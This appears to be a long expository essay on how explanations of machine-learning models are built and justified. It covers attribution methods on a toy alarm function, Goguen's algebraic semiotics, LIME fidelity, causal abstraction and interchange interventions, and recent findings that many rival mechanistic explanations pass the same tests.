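| Feature label | The inputs that activate a feature most | A word or phrase | Weaker activations and exceptions | How someone chose the examples |

Every useful mapping rule drops some information about the model. Joseph Goguen's UC San Diego course notes, *Narrative and Semiotic Morphisms*, give the simple example of mapping a list of numbers to its sum, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 6. The heatmap likewise sums the contributions of all the channels in each cell. A cell where one channel contributes 5 and another −4 gets the same colour as a cell where a single channel contributes 1, so the reader may mistake two strong opposing contributions for one weak one.

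### Producing an explanation and reading it

Software uses the mapping rule to turn activations into the colours of a heatmap. The reader then needs a *code* to interpret those colours as a claim about the classifier, such as "red means that this region raised the score". People often confuse the rule with the code, partly because both seem to explain what the heatmap means.

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines explanation and interpretation separately. Explanation means describing facts about a model, such as its gradients, in a way that helps a person understand them, while interpretation means assigning meaning to the result. The paper argues that the two need a "contract" on how to read the symbols, such as which colours of a heatmap stand for high values, and that the contract must use terms the reader already knows. It mentions semiotics only in passing, remarking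 that classifying objects already presupposes signs, objects and interpreters.

The contract is a helpful idea, but Palacio and colleagues use "interpretation" for two different things. The first is the colour key, a pure convention that a legend next to the picture can settle. They note that there is no deep reason to prefer red to blue for high values, so long as everyone agrees. Their second example is that high values on a chicken's beak indicate that the classifier detected the beak and connects it with the class "chicken". This claim needs evidence, not agreement, because the values might be just as high if the classifier had responded to the orange colour and would have done the same for a traffic cone.

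In other notes for UC San Diego's *Introduction to Semiotics*, Goguen describes designing a sign and understanding one as inferences in opposite directions. A designer knows the source and looks for a good mapping, while an interpreter has only the result and must infer the source, and may have to infer the mapping too. The developer of a heatmap knows f and r and computes e. The radiologist has e and wants to know something about f, and if she is wrong about r, she will be wrong about f, however accurate the heatmap is. Goguen adds that people seldom notice how sophisticated this inference is because it is unconscious and feels effortless.

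### Three rules for one small function

A burglar alarm has two sensors, one on the door and one for motion. Let x₁ be 1 if the door sensor is triggered and 0 if it isn't, let x₂ be the same for motion, and let the alarm's output be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂,

so it goes off only when both sensors are triggered. Suppose both are. There is no mystery about how this function works, so if explanations of it disagree, the disagreement has to come from the rules.

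*Gradient times input* treats the inputs as continuous and multiplies each one by the slope of the output with respect to that input. The slope for x₁ is x₂, which is 1, so x₁ gets 1 × 1 = 1. The same holds for x₂, so the rule gives (1, 1).

*Removal* sets one input at a time to a baseline value, here 0, and records the drop in output. Setting the door sensor to 0 lowers the output from f(1, 1) = 1 to f(0, 1) = 0. Setting the motion sensor to 0 also lowers it to 0, so this rule gives (1, 1) too.

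*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The rule starts from the baseline (0, 0), switches the inputs on one at a time, credits each with the increase in f it causes, and averages the credits over all orders. If the door sensor comes first, it adds f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and the motion sensor then adds f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1. If the motion sensor comes first, it adds 0 and the door sensor adds 1, so the averages are (0.5, 0.5).

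Only the Shapley values add up to the output, 1. The other pairs correctly add up to 2, because each sensor was necessary and removing either one loses the whole output. The rules measure different things. Gradient times input shows that a 1% increase in x₁ would raise the output by 0.01. Removal gives the loss if a sensor had been off, and a Shapley value is a sensor's share of the credit when every order of adding the sensors counts equally. In Peirce's terms, the numbers have different grounds. A chart that shows "door sensor: 1" is therefore not yet an explanation, because the reader can't tell which of these the 1 measures.

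Knowing the rule helps, but the reader of a real explanation doesn't know the function. The table adds two functions that the reader might confuse with the alarm's.

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Gradient times input | Removal | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

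Someone who sees (1, 1) from the removal rule can't tell the product from the sum. If they also know that the output was 1, they can rule out the sum, because its contributions would add up to the output and these add up to 2. Shapley values don't allow this check, because they always add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. For the alarm they are (0.5, 0.5), the same as for a simple average with the same output, so they don't show that both sensors were needed. A reader could easily conclude that one sensor on its own would produce half an alarm.

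The explanation also depends on the method's settings. If the break-in is compared with an open door and no movement, a baseline of (1, 0), the Shapley values become (0, 1) and all the credit goes to the motion sensor. Covering a patch of an X-ray in black isn't neutral either, because healthy lungs look dark. Gradient times input agrees with removal here only because the output is linear in each input separately. For x₁² · x₂ at the same point, gradient times input gives (2, 1) and removal gives (1, 1).

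### Goguen's sign systems and semiotic morphisms

Goguen worked on a general form of this problem, which is how to compare representations when none of them can keep everything. He published the mathematical foundations of his *algebraic semiotics* in 1999 and applied it mostly to user interfaces. Goguen (2000) complained in *Algebraic Semiotics and User Interface Design* that semiotics had studied single signs and single sign systems, such as a novel or a film, but not how signs in one system can represent signs in another, as they do in an interface.

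A *sign system*, in his definition, is a formal theory with several ingredients. A 24-hour clock is enough to illustrate them:

- *Sorts* are the types of sign. The clock has hours, minutes and times.
- *Constructors* build signs from other signs. One constructor makes the time (9, 59) from an hour and a minute.
- *Axioms* limit which signs are possible and how they behave. The minute after (9, 59) is (10, 0), and the minute after (23, 59) is (0, 0).
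- *Levels* rank wholes above their parts, so a time is above its hour and its minute.
- *Priorities* rank signs on the same level by importance. Most people would sooner misread the minute than the hour.

The full definition also includes subsorts and ordinary data such as numbers and colours.

A *semiotic morphism* is a mapping from one sign system, the source, to another, the target. As far as is reasonable, it maps sorts to sorts and constructors to constructors, turns axioms of the source into consequences of the target's axioms, and preserves levels and priorities. It is usually partial, meaning that some of the source has no counterpart in the target. Goguen's *Semiotics, Compassion and Value-Centered Design* gives the example of a table of contents, which is useful because it drops a book's text while keeping its structure and the names of its main parts.

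What a mapping loses depends on what we include in the source theory. Suppose a clock displays the minutes since midnight, so that 9:59 appears as 599. The display keeps the order of times and the step from each minute to the next, but it loses the constructor that combines hours and minutes. In the notes on narrative, Goguen observes that this loss is invisible if the source theory describes a day as a cycle of 1,440 minutes, because the display then preserves everything in the theory. The clock is bad only if the theory includes the social convention of counting in hours and minutes.

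Goguen first considers plain definitions of quality, such as "preserves levels" or "preserves constructors", and finds them of little use because real representations so often fail them. He instead compares morphisms by whether one preserves more levels or more content than another. These comparisons give a partial ordering instead of a numerical scale, so if one display keeps more levels and another keeps more content, neither may be better overall. When a representation can't preserve everything, he favours structure over content (values such as size and colour) and levels over priorities. He also recommends that the most important parts of a sign become correspondingly important parts of its representation. *Algebraic Semiotics* (2020), a blog essay on his work, adds that designers should sacrifice structure and content at lower levels before those at higher ones.

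The essay credits these preferences to detailed psychological and linguistic experiments, but Goguen's slides describe only case studies, on subjects such as scientific visualization and humour, and list "more case studies, more carefully done" as future work. The preferences are therefore best treated as a designer's rules of thumb. They also depend on values. Goguen writes in *More Notes on Algebraic Semiotics, and Other Topics* (UC San Diego) that one can infer what a designer thought important from the levels and priorities of a sign system and from what a morphism preserves. For example, the designer of a heatmap that adds up the channels but keeps the cells separate evidently cared more about the location of features than about their identity.

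His most relevant case study is about explaining mathematical proofs. His group built Kumo, a program that turns proofs into websites, and treated each site as the image of a proof under a semiotic morphism. Students often can't see why a proof contains a certain lemma, because the author describes the machinery that overcame a difficulty but leaves out the difficulty itself. The reason for the lemma is not part of the formal proof, so even a mapping that preserved the whole proof would not convey it. According to the project's web page, UC San Diego's *Algebraic Semiotics*, the group extended the source system to include motivation, background and examples. One site shows an attempt that fails without the lemma before the attempt that succeeds with it. Similarly, no mapping from the pneumonia classifier alone can explain why sick patients' X-rays carry a particular marker.

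### A local surrogate as a semiotic morphism

Goguen's examples do not include trained networks, so treating a surrogate as one of his morphisms extends his theory. This extension depends on the argument that follows.

When LIME fits a linear formula to the bird classifier for one photograph, the classifier is the source system and the explanation is the target system. The source's sorts are pixels, patches, activations and a score. Its constructors are the layers' operations, which build later activations from earlier ones and finally the score, and its axioms are the equations for those operations. The target's sorts are patches that are either visible or covered, a contribution for each patch, and a score. Its one important constructor is addition, and its axiom is the linear formula.

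The morphism maps patches to patches and the score to the score. It keeps the top level and the division of the photograph into parts, and it turns the strength of each patch's influence into a priority, the size of its coefficient. It is undefined on every layer in between. It also replaces the network's constructors with addition, so the explanation loses any joint effect of two patches and all differences within a patch.

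People usually measure how good a surrogate is by its *fidelity*, the closeness of its scores to the network's over a set of altered inputs. If g is the surrogate, w(z) is the weight given to the combination z of visible and covered patches, and f̄ is the weighted average of the network's scores, a common measure is

F = 1 − Σ w(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ w(z)[f(z) − f̄]²,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than the average. LIME gives more weight to combinations close to the original photograph.

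The alarm has four combinations of sensor states, so one can work out its best linear surrogate by hand. The table compares equal weights with local weights, which are divided by four for each sensor that is off.

| | Alarm | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors triggered | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| One triggered | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Neither triggered | 0 | −0.25 | −0.64 |
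| Coefficient of each sensor | | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fidelity | | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Local weights raise the fidelity because the case where neither sensor is triggered now hardly counts, even though the surrogate is much further off there. This is what "local" is supposed to mean, and it is fine if the reader knows. But the weights also change the coefficients. With equal weights they were 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. They are now 0.8, and as the neighbourhood shrinks further they approach 1, the same as the removal values. The same method can therefore give results anywhere between those of two rules meant for different questions, depending on a setting that explanations don't always include.

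The alarm example also shows that fidelity measures only content, which in Goguen's terms is the scores, and not structure, which is how the scores come about. The surrogate with local weights has a fidelity of 0.89, but a reader who sees "0.8 for the door, 0.8 for motion" does not learn that the alarm needs both. The rule "it goes off if both sensors are triggered" has a fidelity of 1 and also preserves the constructor. A linear surrogate gives up structure to preserve content, while Goguen prefers to give up content to preserve structure. This objection is not decisive, because his preference suits people who want an overview, and a developer who only wants to predict the score after covering the beak has reason to prefer content. A list of if-then rules for a classifier with dozens of patches might also be too long for anyone to read.

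A further weakness of fidelity is that it concerns only the inputs on which someone measures it. Palacio and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others, who deliberately built models that fooled both LIME and SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. This works because altered inputs look unlike real ones. A dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates on real cases but not on altered ones, and the surrogate then describes the non-discriminatory behaviour with high fidelity.

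### What the algebra adds to talk of approximation

Most researchers would call the surrogate an approximation of the network, which is accurate but draws attention only to how close the numbers are. The alarm example shows that a surrogate can match the numbers closely and still give a misleading account. If the surrogate is called a morphism, its designer must also list which parts of the network have a counterpart in it and which have none. Explanations that have no common scale can then be compared too. A heatmap and an if-then rule do not approximate the same quantity, but one can still ask which of them preserves the joint effect of two patches.

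The other benefit of morphisms is that they can be composed, which Goguen writes as (f;g)(x) = g(f(x)). Suppose a developer fits a surrogate, plots its five largest coefficients and writes in a report that "the model relies on the beak". Each step is a mapping that loses some information, and later steps can't restore it without outside knowledge. A fidelity of 0.89 describes the surrogate, not the sentence in the report, which is all the manager reading it sees.

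A careful developer could list what a mapping loses without any algebra. In his introductory notes, Goguen compares the theory to arithmetic, which a driver uses roughly to judge whether there is enough fuel to get from San Diego to Los Angeles, and in his slides he advises designers to use the formalism only for difficult decisions. A morphism also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. It maps one description to another, so if the description of the network is wrong, even a mapping that preserves it perfectly will produce a wrong explanation.

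Axioms also fit trained networks poorly. In Goguen's theory, a mapping either preserves an axiom of the source or doesn't, whereas a simple statement about a network, such as "a visible beak raises the junco score", typically holds for most photographs and fails for some. The Lisbon mathematician Carlos Leandro has proposed a theory that allows for degrees. *Categorical semiotics* (Leandro, 2016) and a later version (2024) build sign systems from *sketches*, diagrams of nodes and arrows that the French mathematician Charles Ehresmann introduced to specify mathematical structures. Leandro interprets them with fuzzy sets, which allow degrees of truth between false and true. A diagram is *λ-consistent* with a dataset if what it expresses matches the data to the degree λ.

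Leandro wants to combine knowledge from human specialists and learning algorithms. Their findings come in different languages, so he wants to encode them all as diagrams in a single system. The system could then hold both a doctor's rule and a rule that a program had learned from hospital records, each with its own λ. By 2024 his stated aims also included a framework for defining and analysing deep learning architectures. The important limitation for explanation is that λ relates a rule to *data*, and a rule can fit the hospital's records very well but misdescribe a classifier trained on them. To make λ a measure of faithfulness, one would have to build the dataset from the classifier's own inputs and outputs, and λ would then have much the same strengths and weaknesses as fidelity.

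Algebraic semiotics seems to have had little influence on research into neural networks. The project's page lists websites for a jazz festival and a group of animal shelters among its applications, and the *Algebraic Semiotics* essay includes later applications to video annotation and a logic for free jazz. The essay attributes the theory's limited influence to the fact that experts in semiotics have never heard of the mathematics involved, and acknowledges that the theory would need to offer radical new ideas as well as new formalisms to catch on. Timing probably matters too, since Goguen died several years before deep networks dominated machine learning. Researchers who compare methods by benchmark scores also have little use for a partial ordering that may not identify a best method, especially as his slides end with the question of how to choose the orderings.

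The deeper obstacle is the source system. People gave a clock, a book and a proof their structure, and a designer can write it down before choosing what to preserve. People also gave a trained network its layers, multiplications and additions, but a morphism that preserved all of these would return the several million numbers the reader couldn't understand to begin with. Readers want to know about a different structure, such as whether anything in the network corresponds to a beak and whether the junco score depends on it. Researchers have to discover this structure, usually by intervening on the network. They can use Goguen's theory to compare ways of displaying the structure once they have found it, but the theory provides no method for finding it.

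## What justifies a mapping from model to explanation

A researcher who reports that part of a network detects beaks has chosen one of an enormous number of possible mappings from activations to words. The mapping's *licence* is the reason that justifies choosing it over the others. A licence is necessary because a researcher who is free to use any mapping can find almost any algorithm in almost any large network.

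### If any mapping will do

Philosophers call the argument for this claim the *triviality argument*. It needs three premises:

1. A system runs an algorithm if some mapping pairs the system's states with the algorithm's states, so that each step of the one matches a step of the other.
2. Any function counts as a mapping, including a bare table that lists the pairs one by one.
3. The system passes through enough different states that no state has to appear in the table twice.

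Anyone who wants to find an algorithm in the system can then list the algorithm's states in order and pair each one with the system's state at the time.

The burglar alarm goes off only when both of its sensors are triggered. One evening it goes from "no sensor triggered" to "door sensor triggered" to "both triggered, alarm on". A stone warming in the sun goes from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees. A table that pairs the three alarm states with the three temperatures makes the stone count as running the alarm's program. The only fact about the stone that the table uses is that its temperature changed. Newman's pairing of coins with words works the same way.

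Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. John Searle wrote in 1992 that, by such standards, the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. Both were objecting to theories that explain the mind as a program.

The usual reply is that the table covers only what happened that evening. If nobody had opened the door, the alarm would have stayed silent, but the stone would have warmed up anyway. David Chalmers therefore proposed in 1996 that the system must divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the algorithm and affect one another in the corresponding ways, even in situations that never occur. *Causal abstraction* makes this requirement precise, and researchers can test it on a neural network because they can change any activation and observe the effect.

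### Causal abstraction on one small task

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not. With four inputs a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1, the right answer is the truth value of (a = b) = (c = d).

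The *high-level model* is the algorithm that someone suspects the network of running. Here it has two intermediate variables and an output:

B₁ = 1 if a = b, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if c = d, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

The following network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, solves the task. ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer has four units:

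h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c).

With p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

which is 0.01 if exactly one of the pairs differs and 0 otherwise.

The *map* assigns groups of units to the algorithm's variables. It sets B₁ = 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ = 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C = 1 if y = 0. An *interchange intervention* tests the map by giving one part of the network the value it would have had on a different input:

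1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0), and record h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values. Now p = 1 and q = 0, so y = 0.01 and the answer changes to no.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. B₁ takes its value from the source input, 0, while B₂ stays at 1, so C = 0 and the answer is no.

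The two results agree. If L is the network, H the algorithm, τ the map, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, the general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same output as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interchange interventions on which the two outputs agree. For this network and this map, it is 100%.

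Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that gives the same answers in a different way. One unit, D₁, registers whether a = b, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. Another unit, D₂, computes the whole answer from the four inputs, and the output copies D₂. A probe would find B₁ in D₁ without error. But swapping D₁ between inputs never changes the circuit's output, while swapping B₁ in the algorithm changes its output whenever the two values differ. The circuit and the algorithm therefore agree on only half of all input pairs, no more often than by guessing, so the test correctly rejects the map from D₁ to B₁.

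Networks that learn a task from data are seldom as tidy as one built by hand. In earlier experiments on the same task, Geiger and others could not find separate groups of units for the two comparisons in a trained network. They succeeded once they had rotated the layer's activations, that is, described them in new coordinates that mix the units. If φ is the change of coordinates, h holds the base activations and h* the source activations, the intervention becomes

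h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h*)).

A computer can search for the *alignment map* φ that gives the highest accuracy. This makes the method practical for real networks, but it also brings back the triviality problem.

In the circuit with the idle unit, let φ map (D₁, D₂) to two coordinates. The first is D₁, and the second is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. The second coordinate always equals B₂. Suppose both pairs match, so that both coordinates are 1, and we replace the first with 0. Applying φ⁻¹ gives D₁ = 0, and D₂ also becomes 0 because the second coordinate requires the two to be equal. The output copies D₂ and changes to no, as the algorithm requires. The accuracy is now 100%, although the circuit still never compares B₁ with B₂, because the researcher's software makes that comparison when it computes φ⁻¹.

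### Every algorithm for a task in every network that solves it

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick is available almost everywhere. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one after another. This holds for texts and for digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input. The team proved that a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost surely meets this condition before training if its numbers have unlimited precision.
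- From every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output. Theory allows exceptions, but they seem to be rare in practice.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If all five conditions hold, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map, and every interchange intervention gives the right result. The theorem therefore implies that the network runs every algorithm that produces its outputs, so saying it runs a particular one is uninformative. The theorem doesn't imply that a bird classifier runs a chess program, because the algorithm and the network must give the same outputs.

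The proof relies on the fact that the possible inputs can be listed, while there are far more real numbers than any list can contain. One can therefore choose φ so that every coordinate takes a different value for every state the layer can reach. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, and one can read any variable of any algorithm from it using a table. A swap produces a combination of coordinates that may never occur naturally, so one can choose φ⁻¹ to map it to an unused pattern of activations that the remaining layers convert into the answer the algorithm would give. There are always enough such patterns. As with the idle unit, the map already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only passes them on.

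A proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared three kinds of alignment map: the identity map (one coordinate for each unit), rotations and similar linear maps, and non-linear maps in the form of invertible neural networks. On the task with two pairs, linear maps worked well in the first layers of a small trained network and much worse in the third. With a non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so whether the third layer appears to keep the two comparisons apart depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

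Their second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The team looked for this variable in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers. The two smallest sizes never learn the task, and the largest begins to get it right only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy at every size when the models had random weights. On the smallest models, the maps were less accurate after training than before it, so their accuracy evidently doesn't reflect what a model can do.

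These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but they have limits. A third algorithm for the two pairs copies the first object and computes the answer from it in one step. It stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists when its assumptions hold. The team suspects that the maps it tried were too small. The map also failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. The maps for random models had apparently learned facts about particular names.

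Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough to explain a network without an assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the definition. In their view, a network under such a map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little. The two teams disagree mostly about the word "implement", but both think a mapping needs further justification before it counts as a good explanation.

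### Many explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the trouble comes only from extravagant maps, using networks so small that a computer can check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and a mechanistic explanation should identify which method the network uses and where.

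They tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then interpret its units. The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network with interchange interventions. Testing only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. All these mappings were simple ones that assigned ranges of activation in small groups of units to 0 or 1, with no change of coordinates.

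The number of substantially different explanations is probably lower than these totals. The network has only 18 connections, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, which gives an interpretation few chances to fail. But the problem persisted in other settings. When the team increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping of the second kind. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

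However, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, up to about four gates. Large language models have very many tasks and very many units, so it is hard to guess which effect is stronger in them.

Whether it matters that a model has two different explanations depends partly on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that both can be useful for predicting and controlling the model, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. But a developer who wants to know which unit to repair has a problem if the explanations locate the same step in different places, because they then imply different repairs.

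A different response is that only one of the explanations is true and the tests are too weak to identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the *ur-explanation*, which consists of the computations it performs over its learned representations. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. This means that the state sᵢ that the explanation gives for layer i should be close to the model's activation xᵢ at that layer for the inputs in question.

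This distinction is useful because it rules out a surrogate that gets the scores right by the wrong method. But sᵢ may be a statement such as "the first pair matches", while xᵢ is a list of numbers, so we need a mapping from one to the other to say how close they are. Under the maps from Sutter's theorem, every algorithm for the task matches every layer perfectly. Explanatory faithfulness therefore describes the goal well, but we can't measure it until we know which mappings are admissible.

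### Information, use and misrepresentation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, a co-author of Geiger and Icard, set out three conditions for saying that a vehicle R inside a system represents a property P in a given task:

- *Information*: R carries information about P.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to do the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: R can misrepresent P.

In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ satisfy all three conditions with respect to whether c and d match. They are equal exactly when c = d, and the output depends on them. Setting h₃ to 1 when c = d makes the network treat the pair as different and give the wrong answer. The idle unit D₁ carries perfect information about a and b but fails the second condition.

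Harding's first condition excludes very little in a large network. If no layer loses information about the input, every layer carries information about every property the input has. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence for a mapping, as it was when Zech and colleagues' classifiers turned out to carry traces of the hospital across most of the image. The justification depends mostly on use and misrepresentation, and on other conditions that Harding's list leaves out.

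### Causal use by the model

The most natural justification for mapping a state of the model to an explanation is that the model uses that state, which researchers show by intervening on it. This requirement rules out the stone, the idle unit in its original coordinates, and features that a probe can detect but that don't affect the output.

It fails when the intervention itself creates the effect. In the circuit with the idle unit, the alignment map changed D₂ whenever the researcher meant to change only B₁, and the output followed D₂. Requiring the new state to be normal would not help, because every combination of D₁ and D₂ occurs on some input. Makelov and colleagues described a related problem in language models, where an intervention can change behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. Defenders of the method replied that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and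 steer the model. This is fair if steering is the aim, but it does not show that the model used the pathway before anyone intervened.

### Limits on the map's complexity

If the problem is that maps can do the algorithm's work, one can forbid complicated maps. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. This excludes the trick with the idle unit, since no rotation of D₁ and D₂ can reproduce it. Another reason to allow only linear maps is that the next layer of a network can easily pick up information that lies along a direction in the activations.

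Allowing only linear maps is too strict for some networks. Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. A researcher using only linear maps would miss this scheme. Whether large language models do anything similar is disputed, in part because people disagree about what "linear" covers. For example, days of the week lie on a circle in some models' activations. Sutter and colleagues list this as non-linear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension and say they know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model.

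Requiring the mapping to be linear is also too lenient. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even they can learn part of the answer. The 159 mappings for XOR were also simpler than any rotation.

Between these extremes, one could trade accuracy against complexity, but there is no accepted way to weigh them. Researchers who used probes had the same argument a few years earlier and never settled it. The complexity of the map a model requires may be more informative than any fixed limit on complexity. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. A curve of this kind shows that training made the variable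 recoverable with simpler maps, which a single score of 100% would not reveal. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet formalize this intuition.

### Generalization to new inputs

A mapping fitted to one set of inputs should also hold on others. Geiger and colleagues consider this the most important justification, because people nearly always want an explanation so that they can predict behaviour they have not yet seen. Suppose a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain her success by saying that she compares two comparisons. We should then expect her to solve it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the state we labelled "same" meant at most "same face".

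The test with new names revealed flaws in maps that had scored 100% on familiar names. The same maps had also passed a test on new *sentences* with familiar names. A claim that a map generalizes to new inputs is therefore informative only if it specifies how the inputs were new.

The map for the circuit with the idle unit is correct for all sixteen possible inputs, so testing it on inputs would never reveal that anything was wrong. Changing the network can reveal the problem. Suppose D₂ works like a table with sixteen answers, and a developer retrains the circuit to treat one mismatched pair of values for c and d as a match. In a network that really compares two comparisons, changing B₂ once is enough. In the table, the developer has to change the answers for both a = b and a ≠ b, and training on examples of only one kind would leave the others wrong. This is a reason to test a mapping on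 what the model does after further training, which Geiger and colleagues also include among the things a good explanation should help predict.

### Room for error

A sign is informative only if it can misrepresent its object. On this view, a mapping is admissible only if it allows the model's state to misrepresent the input. An unrestricted mapping tends to fail this condition because its author can adjust it to fit whatever the model does.

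This condition can be hard to apply. A network might handle the two pairs correctly except for one mismatched pair of objects, which it always treats as a match. One can say that it has a variable for "the second pair matches", which is wrong in one case, or a variable for "the second pair matches or is this particular pair", which is never wrong. The second description fits the intervention results better. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation is possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one. They suggest that the simpler description may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the odd case as a mistake and tend to correct it.

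The same choice arises whenever a researcher labels a feature. Suppose a feature in a pneumonia classifier responds to metal side markers and occasionally to a bright collarbone. It could be a marker detector that makes mistakes or a faultless detector of small bright objects. Requiring that an interpretation allow for error doesn't settle which description is right, but the classifier's training might. If responding to collarbones made the classifier's predictions worse, and further training weakened that response, there would be reason to call the response a mistake.

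### Stability across runs and models

If the same mapping works for several networks that learned the same task from different starting points, it is less likely to be an accident of one network. To check this directly, researchers would have to interpret each network separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether two models share an interpretation without first saying what it is. The paper treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

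They approximate this with a test they call *congruity*. For each model, they produce altered versions by changing only components that play no causal part in the behaviour, so the interpretation should stay the same. They then check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own altered version than to those of the other model, after allowing for linear changes of coordinates. If s is the number of times this happens over n rounds, with one comparison for each model per round, the score is

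1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own version about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If each is always closer to its own version, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first applied the test to models whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Models with the same procedure had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detected similarities between related procedures. For sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, earlier work had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit and GPT-2 models use another. The congruity scores matched this grouping, averaging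 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This is useful evidence about pairs of models, but it justifies a mapping only indirectly. For the language models, the test used circuits that other researchers had already identified, so it still requires deciding which components matter. It also measures similarity only up to linear changes, so it relies on the same assumption as the rule that allows only linear maps. And a high score does not show what the shared interpretation is.

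A mapping's stability across models can mislead in both directions. Sutter and colleagues found the ABAB variable in random Pythia models of every size, which would look like impressive agreement to anyone who did not know how powerful the maps were. GPT-2 and Pythia solve the task with different circuits, so a mapping that is correct for one may fail on the other, and that failure is not evidence against the mapping for the first model.

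### A code shared with the interpreter

The last candidate is to accept only mappings into a vocabulary that the explanation's author and reader share, because an explanation has to end in terms its reader knows, such as "same", "beak" or "the order of the names".

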